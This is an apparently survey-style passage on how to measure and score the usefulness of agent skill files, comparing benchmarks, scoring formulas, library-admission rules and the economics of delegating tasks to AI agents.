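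The judge seems even less reliable at labelling successes. It labelled 61.6% of the runs with a skill as successes guided by the skill, and only 0.2% as successes from the agent's own work. But agents passed almost as often without a skill, so most of those successes would probably have happened anyway. The judge also labelled 10.4% of the runs with no earlier experience as successes guided by a skill. This weakens the paper's main explanation, that skills help mostly by giving the agent a procedure to follow. A person checked how the researchers built the 12 labels, but not the labels on all 528 sets.

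The results by type of source run are much clearer because they depend on the grader, not the judge. Agents attempted each task five times per condition.

| Model and harness | Benchmark | No experience | Skill from five successes | Skill from five failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, Codex | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 59.4% | 75.5% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, Codex | SkillsBench | 50.8% | 72.5% | 45.0% |
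| GPT-5.3-Codex, Codex | Terminal-Bench Pro | 53.9% | 74.5% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 50.0% | 79.2% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | SkillsBench | 47.6% | 74.3% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | Terminal-Bench Pro | 56.2% | 66.9% | 46.2% |

Skills made from successful runs raised the pass rate in all six rows, by 21 points on average, and skills made from failed runs lowered it in all six, by 7 points. A failed run can show what to avoid, but a model that has only failed runs has to guess which steps work.

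A large caveat to these gains is that the agents used each skill on the task that had produced it. The model that wrote the skills was told to leave out the task's file paths and data, but a skill could still describe the solution that had worked. The table therefore shows that agents can repeat a success with the help of notes, but not that they can apply the notes to a new task.

Some of the benefit came from telling the skill-writing model which runs had succeeded. With three successes and two failures from Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.3-Codex's pass rate was 78.1% when the skill-writing model had this information and 58.7% when it didn't. But with five successes, Gemini's pass rate on the same benchmark also fell, from 79.2% to 42.3%, when the researchers withheld the outcomes, even though the outcomes should matter little when every run succeeded. The two versions of the skills may have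 differed in other ways, since a model can write a good skill on one attempt and a poor one on the next.

Extra instructions alone don't explain the gains from skills. On 26 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks, Gemini passed 50.0% with no help, 47.7% with a short plan based only on the task's instruction, and 59.2% with a general template for testing its work, drawn from earlier runs. With skills from successful runs, it passed 79.2%.

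### When skills written by models help

In SkillsBench, the skills agents wrote for themselves lowered the pass rate. The agents had to write them before solving the task and without feedback from the grader, so a skill could contain bad advice. For a task on measuring vital signs by radar, the agent-written skill replaced the curated skill's several checks with one script, and the script's limits were too loose to catch its own implausible output. Missing runs may explain a little of the drop. Gemini CLI lacked 8 of its 261 runs, and counting those as failures would lower its pass rate by up to 3 percentage points.

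In all 18 comparisons, agents did better with Tank and Nama's libraries, which models wrote from a list of mistakes in earlier runs, than without skills, though most of the differences could be due to chance. *SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models write good skills once they have experience of the work, using 180 tasks in 30 families. The six tasks in a family call for the same basic procedure. The agent first attempts three of them, and a separate model call writes or revises a skill using summaries of the trajectories and feedback from the grader. The agent then uses the skill, without further revision, on the other three tasks. One hides the need for the skill inside a broader request, one offers a shortcut that passes superficial checks, and one requires several skills together.

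The following table compares the main results. The figures for Lei and colleagues are averages over ten models, for skills revised after failed attempts.

| Study | What the skill's author had | Tested on | Change from no skill (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | The task, not yet solved | Same task | −8.1 to −11.5 |
| Tank and Nama | Mistakes from earlier runs | Same tasks | +0.8 to +12.0 |
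| *Demystifying Agent Skills* | Five successes | Same task | +10.8 to +29.2 |
| *Demystifying Agent Skills* | Five failures | Same task | −2.3 to −10.9 |
| Lei and colleagues | Earlier attempts and feedback | Same tasks | +4.0 |
| Lei and colleagues | Earlier attempts and feedback | New tasks | −2.6 |

Skills written from experience helped on the tasks that supplied the experience but not on related new ones. Skills that a model wrote from only a description of the task family also lowered the pass rate on new tasks, by 2.6 points on average. The skills from experience lowered the pass rate by 5.3 points on tasks with a tempting shortcut, compared with about 1 point on each of the other two kinds. These skills may be replacing the agent's own checks, but pass rates alone can't confirm this.

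These averages are small. Each model attempted 90 new tasks, so 2.6 points is two or three tasks. Still, eight of the ten models did worse with the skills and one did better. Agents given summaries of the earlier trajectories instead of a skill passed 37.6% of the new tasks, compared with 34.7% for agents with no help. Lei and colleagues infer that a model loses useful detail when it turns trajectories into a skill.

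Other studies show that model-written skills can work on tasks other than the original. Skills helped every model on the task variants in *Work2Skill*, and Zhong and colleagues' agents passed 30% of their variants with skills that a model wrote in one attempt, compared with 10% without skills. Those agents passed so few tasks unaided that even a mediocre skill could do little harm. The new tasks in SkillEvolBench were also deliberately harder than the ones the skill came from, while a Work2Skill variant changed only the details. A gain on the original tasks is therefore weak evidence that a skill will help on new ones, especially if the new tasks differ in more than their details.

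### Repairs that researchers have tried

Lei and colleagues tested whether revision repairs a skill, starting with skills that people had edited and deliberately left incomplete. Without revision, these skills lowered the average pass rate on new tasks by 2.4 points compared with no skill. Revising them after failed attempts reduced the loss to 0.7 points, and revising them after every attempt produced a gain of 0.8. Skills that models wrote from scratch followed the same pattern, with a loss of 2.6 points when revised after failures and a gain of 0.4 when revised after every attempt. This agrees with the finding that successful runs make better source material. Even the largest gain, however, was less than one extra task in 90.

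Adding more material didn't help. When Lei and colleagues required every revision to add or update a script, reference file or other resource, the gain of 0.8 points for the human-edited skills fell to zero, and the gain of 0.4 for the others became a loss of 1.1. This is a fairer test of whether bigger skills work better than SkillsBench's comparison is, because the tasks were the same, though it concerns extra files and not longer instructions.

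Another approach is to test a skill before keeping it. Of the tools Tank and Nama used, Anthropic's compares results with and without each draft skill and keeps the draft only if it improves them, while OpenAI's checks only that the files have the right structure. Across all comparisons, the Anthropic libraries had 192 gains and 104 regressions, and the OpenAI libraries had 177 and 116. But Tank and Nama's own tool, which has the model criticise its draft without running it, had 184 gains and also only 104 regressions. Testing the drafts therefore didn't clearly prevent harm, and a skill that improves a few test prompts can still break other tasks.

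Tank and Nama also describe systems that screen skills for harm. ASSAY hides skills at random to estimate each one's effect, then hides those it predicts will hurt a given task. GRASP accepts a new skill only if it causes no more than a set number of regressions on separate test tasks. These methods can keep out a bad skill without anyone knowing why it is bad, but they may also discard a mostly useful skill that has one faulty instruction. If the system hides only a skill's instructions, its description can still influence the agent.

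Editing the faulty instruction would keep the rest of the skill, but the evaluator has to test the edited skill against the original. Tan and colleagues rewrote skills to emphasise instructions that agents had broken, but didn't re-run the originals. A proper test would run both versions several times each on the failed task, on tasks that used to pass, and on new tasks of the same kind. If the evaluator tries only the failed task, an edit that fixes it but breaks two others will look like an improvement.

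## Turning the measurements into a quality score

An evaluator may now have pass rates, invocation rates, regression counts, model-judge labels and costs for a single skill. Someone choosing between ten skills needs a shorter summary. To produce a published score, the evaluator chooses which dimensions to report, puts them on one scale, weights them and states the uncertainty. Each step involves a judgement that can change which skill ranks highest.

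Dimensions such as correctness, safety and cost have different units, so most schemes convert them to a scale from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. The conversion can favor some skills over others. In SkillCT, Sun and colleagues give a tool-use score of 1 if the agent plans to use one to five tools but 0.6 if it plans to use none, so a skill that needs no tools loses points.

SkillCT's overall score is a plain average of nine dimensions, and weighting them equally is itself a choice. Three of them measure only the skill's text, so a third of the score depends on the text alone.

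To state the uncertainty of a lift, the evaluator can average the runs within each task, subtract the no-skill average from the with-skill average, and calculate

95% interval ≈ average difference ± 1.96 × s / √T

where s is the standard deviation of the differences over T tasks. A score that combines several dimensions has no such simple formula. Instead, the evaluator can draw tasks at random with replacement, recalculate the whole score, and repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

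### One number, a profile or a set of conditions

A single number makes skills easy to rank, but a high mark in one dimension can hide a low mark in another. A profile reports each dimension separately, so readers can decide what matters to them, but two skills may then have no clear order.

An evaluator can also require a skill to meet every condition in a set, just as Sediqin and colleagues require a trusted pass to clear every check. A strong result on one condition then cannot make up for failing another. But each added condition is another chance for measurement error to make a good skill fail. If a good skill has a 95% chance of meeting each of five conditions, and the errors are independent, it meets all five only 77% of the time.

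### SkillTester's utility and security scores

SkillTester, the tool by Wang and colleagues, publishes one score for utility and another for security and doesn't combine them. For utility, an agent attempts each task once with the skill and once without it:

utility = (1/T) × Σ (g × v), summed over all T tasks

Here g is 1 if the agent opened the skill and 0 if it didn't, and v is the value of the result:

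- 0 if the run with the skill fails
- 100 if the run with the skill passes and the run without it fails
- between 20 and 100 if both pass, depending on cost

When both runs pass, SkillTester calculates an efficiency score for tokens, 50 − 25 × log₂(tokens with the skill ÷ tokens without it), and limits it to between 0 and 100. (It adds 1 to each token count to avoid dividing by zero.) It does the same for time and averages the two scores. If the average, e, is 50 or more, it becomes the task's value. Otherwise, the value is 20 + 0.6e, so a successful run never gets less than 20.

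A skill that leaves token use and time unchanged therefore scores 50. One that doubles the tokens but takes the same time has an average efficiency of 37.5 and a value of 42.5. A skill that cuts both tokens and time to a quarter scores 100, the same as one that makes a failed task succeed.

These rules can give very different skills the same score. In each of these invented cases, the agent opened the skill on all ten tasks.

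| Results on ten tasks | Lift (points) | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| All pass with and without the skill, at equal cost | 0 | 50 |
| Five gains, five tasks that fail both times | 50 | 50 |
| Five gains, five regressions | 0 | 50 |

The utility score gives zero both to a regression and to a task that fails with and without the skill, so it can't show that a skill does harm. It also depends heavily on how easy the tasks are. If a skill has no effect on results or cost, its expected score is 50 when agents always pass, 48 when each run has an 80% chance of passing, and 37.5 when the chance is 50%. Readers need the no-skill pass rate to interpret the score.

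Giving no credit when the agent doesn't open the skill is sensible, because the skill's instructions can't have caused the success. But a skill also scores zero on a task where the agent rightly works without it. And if the skill's description alone misleads the agent, as Tank and Nama suspect it can, the score doesn't distinguish that harm from no effect.

For security, SkillTester runs probes in three groups: abnormal behaviour, permission boundaries and sensitive data. Each group's score is the percentage of probes that the skill passes, and the security score is the average of the three. A score of 100 is labelled "Pass", 80 or more is "Caution", and anything lower is "Risky". A skill that fails six of ten sensitive-data probes but passes every probe in the other two groups scores (100 + 100 + 40) ÷ 3 = 80, so it is still labelled "Caution". Wang and colleagues point out that the score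 doesn't account for the severity of failures, and they describe their settings as a starting point that needs further calibration.

### NVIDIA's five dimensions

The chip company NVIDIA publishes skills for its own software and tests them with SkillEvaluator, an open-source tool that it also wrote. The tool checks a skill's files, looks for overlap with other skills, and then has agents attempt tasks with and without the skill. In a post on the results for more than 300 of its skills, NVIDIA (2026) reports these averages for Claude Code and Codex, out of 100:

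| Dimension | What it measures | Without skill | With skill | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Whether the final answer is right | 46 | 87 | +41 |
| Discoverability | Whether the skill loads when relevant and only then | 42 | 82 | +40 |
| Effectiveness | Whether the agent reaches the goal by the expected workflow | 39 | 78 | +39 |
| Efficiency | Whether the agent avoids wasted steps | 43 | 78 | +35 |
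| Security | Whether the agent avoids unsafe operations and leaks | 97 | 98 | +1 |

The average lift over all five is 31 points. A company took these measurements on its own skills, using tasks written for them. The measurements also cover only published skills. NVIDIA's *Evaluate Agent Skills Before Publication* explains that a poor result in the live test can block publication, so the averages probably leave out some of the skills that did worst.

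Part of the lift is built into the scoring. NVIDIA acknowledges that Discoverability and Efficiency reward an agent for finding and reading the skill, which it can't do without the skill. If a skill raised those two scores by the average amounts and left the other three unchanged, its overall lift would be 15 points, even though the agent's answers were no better.

*Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (Kevin, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method behind SkillEvaluator and shows how much the choice of measures can affect the result. In 947 paired cases from 58 NVIDIA production skills, the average lift was 21.3 points on the full set of measures but 18.0 on accuracy and reaching the goal alone. The 95% interval for the larger figure, 19.7 to 23.0, is probably too narrow if the cases were treated as independent, because many of them share a skill.

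Lifts also varied widely around the averages. NVIDIA found lifts from about 2 to 46 points across products, compared with a gap of about 5 points between the two harnesses. It ran 85% of the skills with one attempt per task and the rest with two, and published no confidence intervals. An individual skill's score is therefore much less certain than the catalogue average.

SkillEvaluator also turns the profile into a verdict. Each dimension passes at 0.7 or above on a scale from 0 to 1, and a skill gets "PASS" only if every configured dimension passes for at least one agent. A skill can therefore pass on its Codex results even if it does badly in Claude Code. It can also pass without improving agents' performance if they already do its tasks well. A skill that raises correctness from 0.10 to 0.65 fails, though it may be far more useful than one that passes without improving anything.

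According to NVIDIA's *Reports & Results*, a lift of at least 0.05 counts as a pass, a drop of at least 0.10 counts as a failure, and anything between is within the noise. These limits don't change with the number of tasks. Suppose a skill has no effect, and each of 20 tasks is run once per condition with an even chance of passing each time. The lift would then count as a pass 44% of the time, a failure 32% and noise 24%. Scores with partial credit may vary less, but fixed limits still can't replace an interval around the measured lift.

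Evaluators need pass^k to measure whether a skill makes success more repeatable, because it requires all k attempts to succeed. NVIDIA also recommends pass@k for this, which is a mistake because pass@k requires only one success. Evaluators can't calculate pass^k if they stop after the first pass, an option NVIDIA's *Tier 3* offers to save money.

The name of a score can also be misleading. NVIDIA's documentation describes Efficiency as using fewer tool calls and tokens, but NVIDIA's post explains that the tool tracks tokens separately. In one example from the post, a skill called cuopt-install raised token use from 25,227 to 55,582. Readers concerned about cost therefore need the token count, regardless of the Efficiency score.

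### How weights can mislead

Arcade.dev, a company that builds tools for AI agents, has graded about 39,000 public skills in an index called SkillBench (not to be confused with SkillsBench). The overall score is a weighted average of six dimensions:

| Dimension | Weight |
|---|---|
| Safety and malicious intent | 35% |
| Tool boundary (whether the skill declares and respects limits on access) | 25% |
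| Workflow quality | 12% |
| Provenance and maintenance | 10% |
| Portability and standards | 10% |
| Discoverability and activation | 8% |

A skill that got zero for workflow quality and full marks elsewhere would score 88. Arcade.dev gives an A to any skill with 85 or more, so a skill whose procedure is worthless could get the top grade. If it also got zero for discoverability, its total would still be 80.

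The weights are reasonable for a company that mainly wants to avoid dangerous skills, but risky skills can still get high grades. Arcade.dev rates 28,742 of 39,014 skills as an elevated safety risk, which leaves 10,272 that are not. Since 16,223 skills have an A or a B, at least 5,951 of those must be an elevated risk. Arcade.dev warns in a follow-up post that a passing grade doesn't guarantee safety.

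Arcade also gives an F to any skill with a confirmed-malicious signature, regardless of its other marks, according to Arcade.dev's *How SkillBench scores a skill*. But the announcement lists 7,034 skills that tripped a hard safety gate and only 951 with an F, so most of the 7,034 must have another grade or fall outside the graded total.

Workflow quality depends on whether the skill sets out a focused procedure for one job, and discoverability is judged from the skill's metadata alone. The announcement doesn't describe any agent attempting a task with a skill, so an A isn't evidence that the skill raises a pass rate.

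### Scores from the document alone

Scoring a skill without running it takes much less computation, and the simplest method is to check its document against rules. Kevin and colleagues applied about 50 rules to 145 skills and also had a model judge rate the same documents for qualities such as clear instructions and good examples. The rules passed 94.5% of the skills and the judge passed 86.2%, but their rankings hardly agreed. Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.14. The two methods may measure different real qualities, but neither score can serve as a measure of overall quality.

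Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SkillEval*, take a different approach, using a language model's internal representation of the document. They score six properties, such as technical detail, a complete workflow and advice on failures:

1. They collect pairs of skills that differ mainly in one property. For technical detail, one document might name exact parameters and file formats while its partner gives only general advice.
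2. They feed both to Qwen3.5-9B and record its hidden states, the lists of numbers that the model calculates as it processes the text.
3. They subtract the weaker document's numbers from the stronger one's, remove the part associated with document length, and average the differences over all pairs. This gives a direction, b.
4. They score a new document by multiplying its own numbers, h, by b and adding up the results (s = h · b).

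On 518 held-out documents, the scores ranked a randomly chosen strong document above a randomly chosen weak one 87% of the time, averaged over the six properties. A method based on headings and similar features did so 64% of the time, and length alone did so 54% of the time. A document counts as strong here if it has the property, whether or not the skill helps an agent.

Han, Li and colleagues compared five of the scores with lift on SkillsBench, using GPT-5.5 in Codex with three runs per condition. The correlations between predicted and observed lift ranged from 0.779 to 0.787, so each score accounts for about 61% of the variation in lift. Combining all the metrics lowered the correlation to 0.716. These results are the best evidence so far that a document score can predict measured behaviour, but the sample mixed strong skills with weak ones. Much of the correlation could come from separating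 those two groups, which is easier than ranking ten competently written skills.

Even a better document score couldn't predict which tasks a skill will help with, because the document is the same for every task. In their own results, the same spreadsheet skill had almost no effect on some tasks and a large effect on others, with a difference of up to 66.7 points.

The scores may be more useful for revising a skill. When a model used the scores to rewrite skills, the average result on SkillsBench tasks rose from 18.6% to 48.1%. Rewriting without the scores raised it to 38.3%, so the scores account for about 10 points of the 29.5-point gain.

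### Estimating behaviour from similar skills

Sun and colleagues try to predict how agents will behave with a new skill by using results from similar skills. They assessed 4,098 public skills on nine dimensions. Three of the scores come from formulas applied to the skill's text, four from models' responses to test requests, and two from people's judgements. For a new skill, the method calculates the three text scores directly. It estimates the other six by averaging the scores of the eight assessed skills with the most similar wording, giving more weight to closer matches.

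They checked the estimates on 820 skills left out of the reference set. The typical error below is the root mean square, which gives extra weight to large errors. The last column shows how much the scores vary across all 4,098 skills.

| Dimension | Correlation with full assessment | Typical error | Standard deviation of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between models | 0.245 | 0.057 | 0.056 |
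| Efficiency | 0.291 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Stability when the request is reworded | 0.339 | 0.071 | 0.074 |
| Suitable task scope | 0.517 | 0.174 | 0.193 |
| Actions that match the stated aim | 0.565 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Handling of unsuitable requests | 0.670 | 0.039 | 0.051 |

For most dimensions, the table doesn't support Sun and colleagues' conclusion that the estimates reliably approximate the full assessment. Giving every skill the average score would produce a typical error about equal to the standard deviation, and the method does no better than that for agreement between models or for efficiency. It does best on unsuitable requests, but still leaves most of the variation there unexplained.

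The full assessment is also a weak standard. Its agreement score compares the models' answers on whether the skill applies, the number of steps in their plans and the tools they choose. If four models produce the same wrong plan, the skill still gets full marks for agreement. On 140 skills, people gave an average of 0.554 for handling unsuitable requests, while the full assessment gave 0.916. Sun and colleagues attribute this gap to people marking down skills that state no limits, even though agents often reject unsuitable requests in practice.

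Some indirect evidence suggests that the scores relate to task success. After a model revised skills to raise their SkillCT scores, the average task success rate rose from 89.6% to 96.0%. But the test did not compare these revisions with ones made without the scores, and such revisions produced most of the improvement in the SkillEval experiment.

### Cost, and what a document score can replace

SkillEval takes about 0.85 seconds to score a typical document on all six properties using one H200 data-centre chip. At the measured average rate of 0.88 documents per second, one chip could score two million skills in about 26 days. Sun and colleagues also claim savings in time and tokens but give no figures for them.

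Running agents costs far more. NVIDIA estimates the number of runs as tasks × agents × attempts × conditions, so 20 tasks, one agent, five attempts and two conditions would take 200 runs. Li and colleagues recorded an average cost of about $6 a run for Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. At that rate, the test would cost about $1,200. Shorter tasks and cheaper models would reduce the cost, but nobody could test every published skill this way.

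Document scores can therefore replace some reading by people. Evaluators can use them to find missing fields, vague instructions and missing advice on handling failures, and to choose which skills to run first. Evaluators still need the runs because, as Kevin and colleagues point out, a document check can't show whether an agent opens the skill, runs the right script or reports the output correctly. Lift, regressions and pass^k all come from graded runs, so those entries should be blank in a report that has only a document score.

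### What a score report should state

A usable report gives readers enough detail to repeat the test and to judge whether it applies to them. Here is an invented example for a PDF skill:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Skill version | 1.3, with a checksum of the whole folder |
| Model | Exact name and version |
| Harness | Name, version and settings, with a list of other installed skills |
| Tasks | 40 (15 on extraction, 15 on forms, 10 on merging), graded by a fixed program |
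| Number of runs | Five per task in each condition, 400 in total |
| Lift | 13 points, from 61% to 74% (95% interval 4 to 22) |
| Regressions | Three tasks passed less often with the skill, one of which still did in ten further runs per condition |
| Consistency | pass^5 rose from 37.5% to 55% |
| Cost | $0.40 per run without the skill, $0.55 with it |
| Date of the runs | 1 October 2026 |

The checksum is a short code calculated from the files. It changes if anyone edits them, so it can detect edits to a script or reference file even when the author doesn't change the version number. The interval is based on an assumed standard deviation of 30 points in the lift across tasks, which gives a margin of about 9 points (1.96 × 30 ÷ √40).

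If the report also includes an overall score, it should give the formula and the weights so readers who care more about cost or safety can recalculate it. It should also list any runs without a score. SkillEvaluator leaves missing scores out of its averages instead of counting them as zero. This is fair if the grader crashed, but it inflates the skill's average if the skill caused the crash.

NVIDIA's report card, a BENCHMARK.md file that accompanies each evaluated skill, already covers part of this list. It gives the agents, the date, the mix of tasks and the scores in both conditions. If a required scanner produces no trustworthy evidence, the verdict is "INCOMPLETE", and if the live test didn't run, the card gives the reason. Adding the number of regressions, pass^k and an interval for the lift would make the card much more informative about reliability.

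## Using the scores to decide what to trust and delegate

A pass rate can guide a decision only after someone has put a value on success and failure. Suppose a completed task is worth 10 to a company, a failure that nobody notices costs 90, and not delegating the task is worth 0. If the agent succeeds with probability p, delegating without review is worth, on average,

10p − 90(1 − p) = 100p − 90

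This is positive only if p is above 90%.

The company could also pay someone to review each result. Suppose a review costs 3 and catches 80% of failures, and that a failure caught in time causes no further loss. Only a fifth of failures then do damage, and the average value is

10p − 0.2 × 90(1 − p) − 3 = 28p − 21

This is positive above 75%. Review remains the better choice up to about 96%, where its cost equals the damage it prevents.

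| Success rate | Value without review | Value with review |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | −20.0 | −1.4 |
| 78% | −12.0 | +0.8 |
| 85% | −5.0 | +2.8 |
| 95% | +5.0 | +5.6 |
| 98% | +8.0 | +6.4 |

A skill's lift isn't enough to decide whether to delegate. A skill that raises the success rate from 70% to 80% makes reviewed delegation worthwhile. One that raises it from 34% to 51%, roughly the average improvement in SkillsBench, has a larger lift, but delegating would still lose money with or without review.

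The company has to estimate p from a test. If the agent passed 19 of 20 runs, the one-sided 95% lower bound on its success rate is about 78%. That is above the 75% needed for delegation with review but below the 90% needed for delegation without it, so the result supports delegating only with review. Using the same bound, the agent would need 29 passes in a row before unreviewed delegation beat not delegating, and 71 before it beat delegation with review.

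A company that can absorb some losses might use an average of the plausible success rates instead of the lower bound. If it considered every rate equally likely before the test, that average is 91%. Delegating is then worth 4.5 with review and 0.9 without, so delegating with review is still the better choice.

The reviewers' catch rate is also an estimate. If reviewers catch only half the failures, delegation with review needs a success rate above 87%, and 19 passes in 20 no longer justify it under the cautious rule. The company can measure the catch rate by mixing known faulty results into the reviewers' work.

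### Deciding which skills enter a library

A company that collects skills needs a rule for admitting new ones, and *GRASP* (Moll, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that limits regressions. The system builds a small library of written instructions while an agent practises. After each batch of 48 tasks, a language model groups the failures by cause and proposes up to four edits, each of which adds, changes or removes a skill. The system then tests each edit on up to 36 earlier tasks, half that the agent had failed and half that it had passed.

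The system also re-runs those tasks with the current library. F₀ is the number of previously failed tasks that now pass, and R₀ is the number of previously passed tasks that now fail. F and R are the same counts with the edit in place. The system accepts an edit only if

(F − F₀) − (R − R₀) > 0 and R ≤ R₀

The second condition is the regression budget. Suppose the current library has F₀ = 4 and R₀ = 2. An edit with F = 9 and R = 3 has a net gain of four tasks, but the system rejects it for failing one more of the previously passed tasks. An edit with F = 6 and R = 2 has a net gain of only two tasks but qualifies.

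Re-running the current library provides the control that Tank and Nama lacked, since it shows how many results change without any edit. Useless edits can still be accepted by chance. If each previously failed task has a 20% chance of passing and each previously passed task has an 80% chance, an edit that does nothing will meet both conditions more than a third of the time. A larger set of tasks would make harmful edits easier to reject but would hardly change how often useless edits are accepted. Requiring a bigger net gain would reduce that rate.

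Moll and colleagues tested the rule mainly on MedAgentBench, where agents look up patient records and enter orders on a test server. The benchmark checks the agent's answers and the state of the server, not whether the care would be good for a patient. These are the results for gpt-oss-120b on held-out tasks:

| Rule for accepting edits | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| No skills | 40.6% |
| Accept everything, one proposal per batch | 40.1% |
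| Accept everything, four proposals per batch | 63.5% |
| Require a net gain, with no regression budget | 81.8% |
| Require a net gain and stay within the regression budget | 88.8% |

Checking the edits made the largest difference. The regression budget seems to add another 7 points, but the size of that benefit is uncertain because the full method's results had a standard deviation of 5.8 points between training runs. The other four models improved by 17 to 40 points with the full method.

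The method did less well elsewhere. On a second version of the benchmark, GPT-4.1 scored 70.5% without skills and 70.3% with them. Outside medicine, gpt-oss-120b gained 28 points on simulated household tasks and 21 on a shopping site, but only 1 on open-ended work in an operating system. Moll and colleagues conclude that the method works best when similar tasks recur and a program can verify the results. The checks also take about 411 runs per batch.

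### Hiding skills that don't suit the task

Even a skill that deserves its place in the library may be wrong for some tasks. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Skills Help*, explain how ASSAY tests for this by hiding skills at random. An agent attempts 15 development tasks 12 times each. Every time, each skill has a 40% chance of being in the prompt. A skill's score on a task is

(pass rate in runs with the skill) − (pass rate in runs without it)

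The other skills also vary at random, so the score averages over many combinations of them. The procedure takes 180 runs per model, however many skills the library contains.

The scores for individual tasks are very noisy, since each comes from comparing about five runs with seven. Wang, Zhou and colleagues put the standard deviation at up to 0.29. This undermines one of their main claims, that nearly every skill helps on some tasks and hurts on others. They base this claim on finding that, for over 90% of 103 skills, the highest and lowest scores across the 15 tasks differed by more than 0.40. If a skill had no effect and every score had a standard deviation of 0.29, its highest and lowest scores would differ by about 1.0 on average. Even with half that standard deviation, they would differ by about 0.5. The researchers acknowledge that they have too few runs to test the individual scores.

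To reduce the noise, ASSAY takes a weighted average of each skill's scores on the eight development tasks whose instructions are most similar to the new task's. It hides the skills whose average is sufficiently negative, about five or six per task. If too few skills would remain, it uses the whole library.

The results on new tasks are better evidence that the scores are informative. AppWorld is a benchmark of tasks in simulated consumer apps. On its 417 harder tasks, GPT-5.1 passed 52.5% without skills, 49.9% with an existing skill library, and 66.4% after ASSAY had revised and filtered that library. Part of the increase came from five hand-written procedures that ASSAY adds and never hides. On the 168 easier tasks, about 6 points came from these procedures, 2 from revising the library, and 7.5 from hiding skills for each task. Hiding the best-scoring skills instead lowered performance by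 4.7 points, so a shorter prompt alone doesn't explain the benefit.

With ASSAY, GPT-4.1 improved from 68.0% to 73.9% on 115 customer-service tasks, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't improve.

*SkillsInjector* (2026), which also selects skills for each task, tested nine thresholds for admitting a skill to the prompt. Admitting every skill gave about the same pass rate as admitting none. A wide range of thresholds in between did better, so the exact threshold may matter less than having one.

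Tank and Nama object that screening methods don't measure how a skill affects an agent that never opens it. The objection hardly applies to GRASP or ASSAY, because both put the skills' text directly into the prompt, and the measured effect includes everything that text does. It does apply to Skill Following, a method described in *Artifact-to-Capability* (2026), because that method compares results only on tasks where the agent retrieved the skill. GRASP and ASSAY still don't test whether an agent would open the right SKILL.md file after seeing only its description, so a company using ordinary skill folders has to check that itself.

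### Choosing between agents

A company may also have several agents to choose from. Reputation systems usually give each agent one overall score, but an agent that handles payments well may be poor at phone tasks. In *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, Xia and Wang (2026) therefore study R(i | k), the trust to place in agent i for a task in category k. They call this skill-conditional trust, although their "skills" are task categories, not folders of instructions.

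Dividing an agent's record into categories leaves few results in each. Xia and Wang make up for this by borrowing results from related categories:

R(i | k) ≈ Σ(w × n × s) ÷ Σ(w × n), summed over all categories

Here n is the agent's number of attempts in a category and s is its average score there. The weight w is 1 for category k itself and lower for the others. Suppose an agent has passed its only bill-splitting task and 18 of 24 payment tasks, and payments have a weight of 0.1. Its estimate for bill-splitting is (1 + 0.1 × 24 × 0.75) ÷ (1 + 0.1 × 24), or 0.82. Without borrowing from the payment tasks, the estimate would be 1.0, based on a single task.

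In simulations, borrowing results across categories helped most when the agents differed widely, had few results per category, and performed similarly across related categories. With one result per agent and category, choices fell short of the best possible choice by an average of 10.7 percentage points with borrowing, compared with 17.6 without it. When the categories were unrelated, borrowing with fixed weights made the choices worse.

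Xia and Wang also offer a test, which uses only existing logs, for whether separate scores are worth having. It compares three ways of assigning tasks:

- always use the agent with the best overall average
- use the best agent for each category
- use the best agent for each individual task

The test supports using separate scores if choosing an agent for each category raises the success rate by at least 3 percentage points over using a single agent, choosing one for each task raises it by at least 5, and no agent is best in every category. It supported separate scores on 168 AppWorld tasks with 14 agents, where the success rate was 48.8% with the single agent, 54.2% when choosing by category and 79.8% when choosing by task.

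This test is too easy to pass, because it uses the same results to choose the best agents and to score them. On those results, choosing the best agent for each category can never do worse than using one agent throughout, and it will usually do better through luck. Suppose 14 agents each have an independent 50% chance of passing every task, and there are seven categories of 24 tasks. Choosing the best agent for each category would appear to beat the best single agent by about 11 points, even though no agent is a specialist. The real agents differed in overall ability and attempted the same tasks, so luck probably contributed less, but it may still explain some or all of the 5.4-point gain. A fair test would choose the agents on half of the tasks and score them on the other half.

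Luck could also explain why the gain in average score was smaller when there were more results per agent and category. The gain was 6 to 9 points when Xia and Wang split the tasks by difficulty, leaving 9 to 12 results per agent and category. It was 4 points with 24 results and 1 point with about 48, in a separate set of harder tasks. They attribute the differences mainly to how closely the categories are related.

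People can also manipulate reputations, and they have more opportunities to do so when evidence from one category counts toward another. A company should therefore want some direct evidence from the kind of task it plans to delegate.

### Giving agents profiles of each other

Agents can also delegate to other agents. *DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do this better when given profiles of their peers. It gave 11 models a tool for handing part of a task to any of the others. The tasks came from three existing benchmarks, covering general research, customer service and software function calls. The profiles were based on trajectories from about a fifth of the tasks, and the rest were used for the test.

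A fixed program assigned the steps in each trajectory to seven capabilities, such as finding information or following a policy. The researchers then made three kinds of profile for each model. The first was a summary that a person compiled from public sources. The second listed statistics from the trajectories, including pass rates and costs for each capability. For the third, two outside models read the trajectories and wrote descriptions.

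| Information about the other models | Delegations to the best-rated model |
|---|---|
| Names only | 14.2% |
| Summary from public sources, in the prompt | 7.5% |
| Statistics from trajectories, in the prompt | 20.8% |
| Descriptions by model judges, in the prompt | 15.5% |
| Statistics from trajectories, only on request | 29.5% |

Choosing one of the other ten models at random would find the best one about 10% of the time. With statistics on request, the rate was 29.5%, though this comes from only 122 delegations. The comparison also favours the statistics, because the researchers used the same pass rates to define the best model, so an agent that followed a wrong profile would still score well. Some profiles were based on few tasks. Claude Opus 4.7's 82% for following policies, for example, came from 9 passes in 11 tasks, which gives a lower bound of about 53%.

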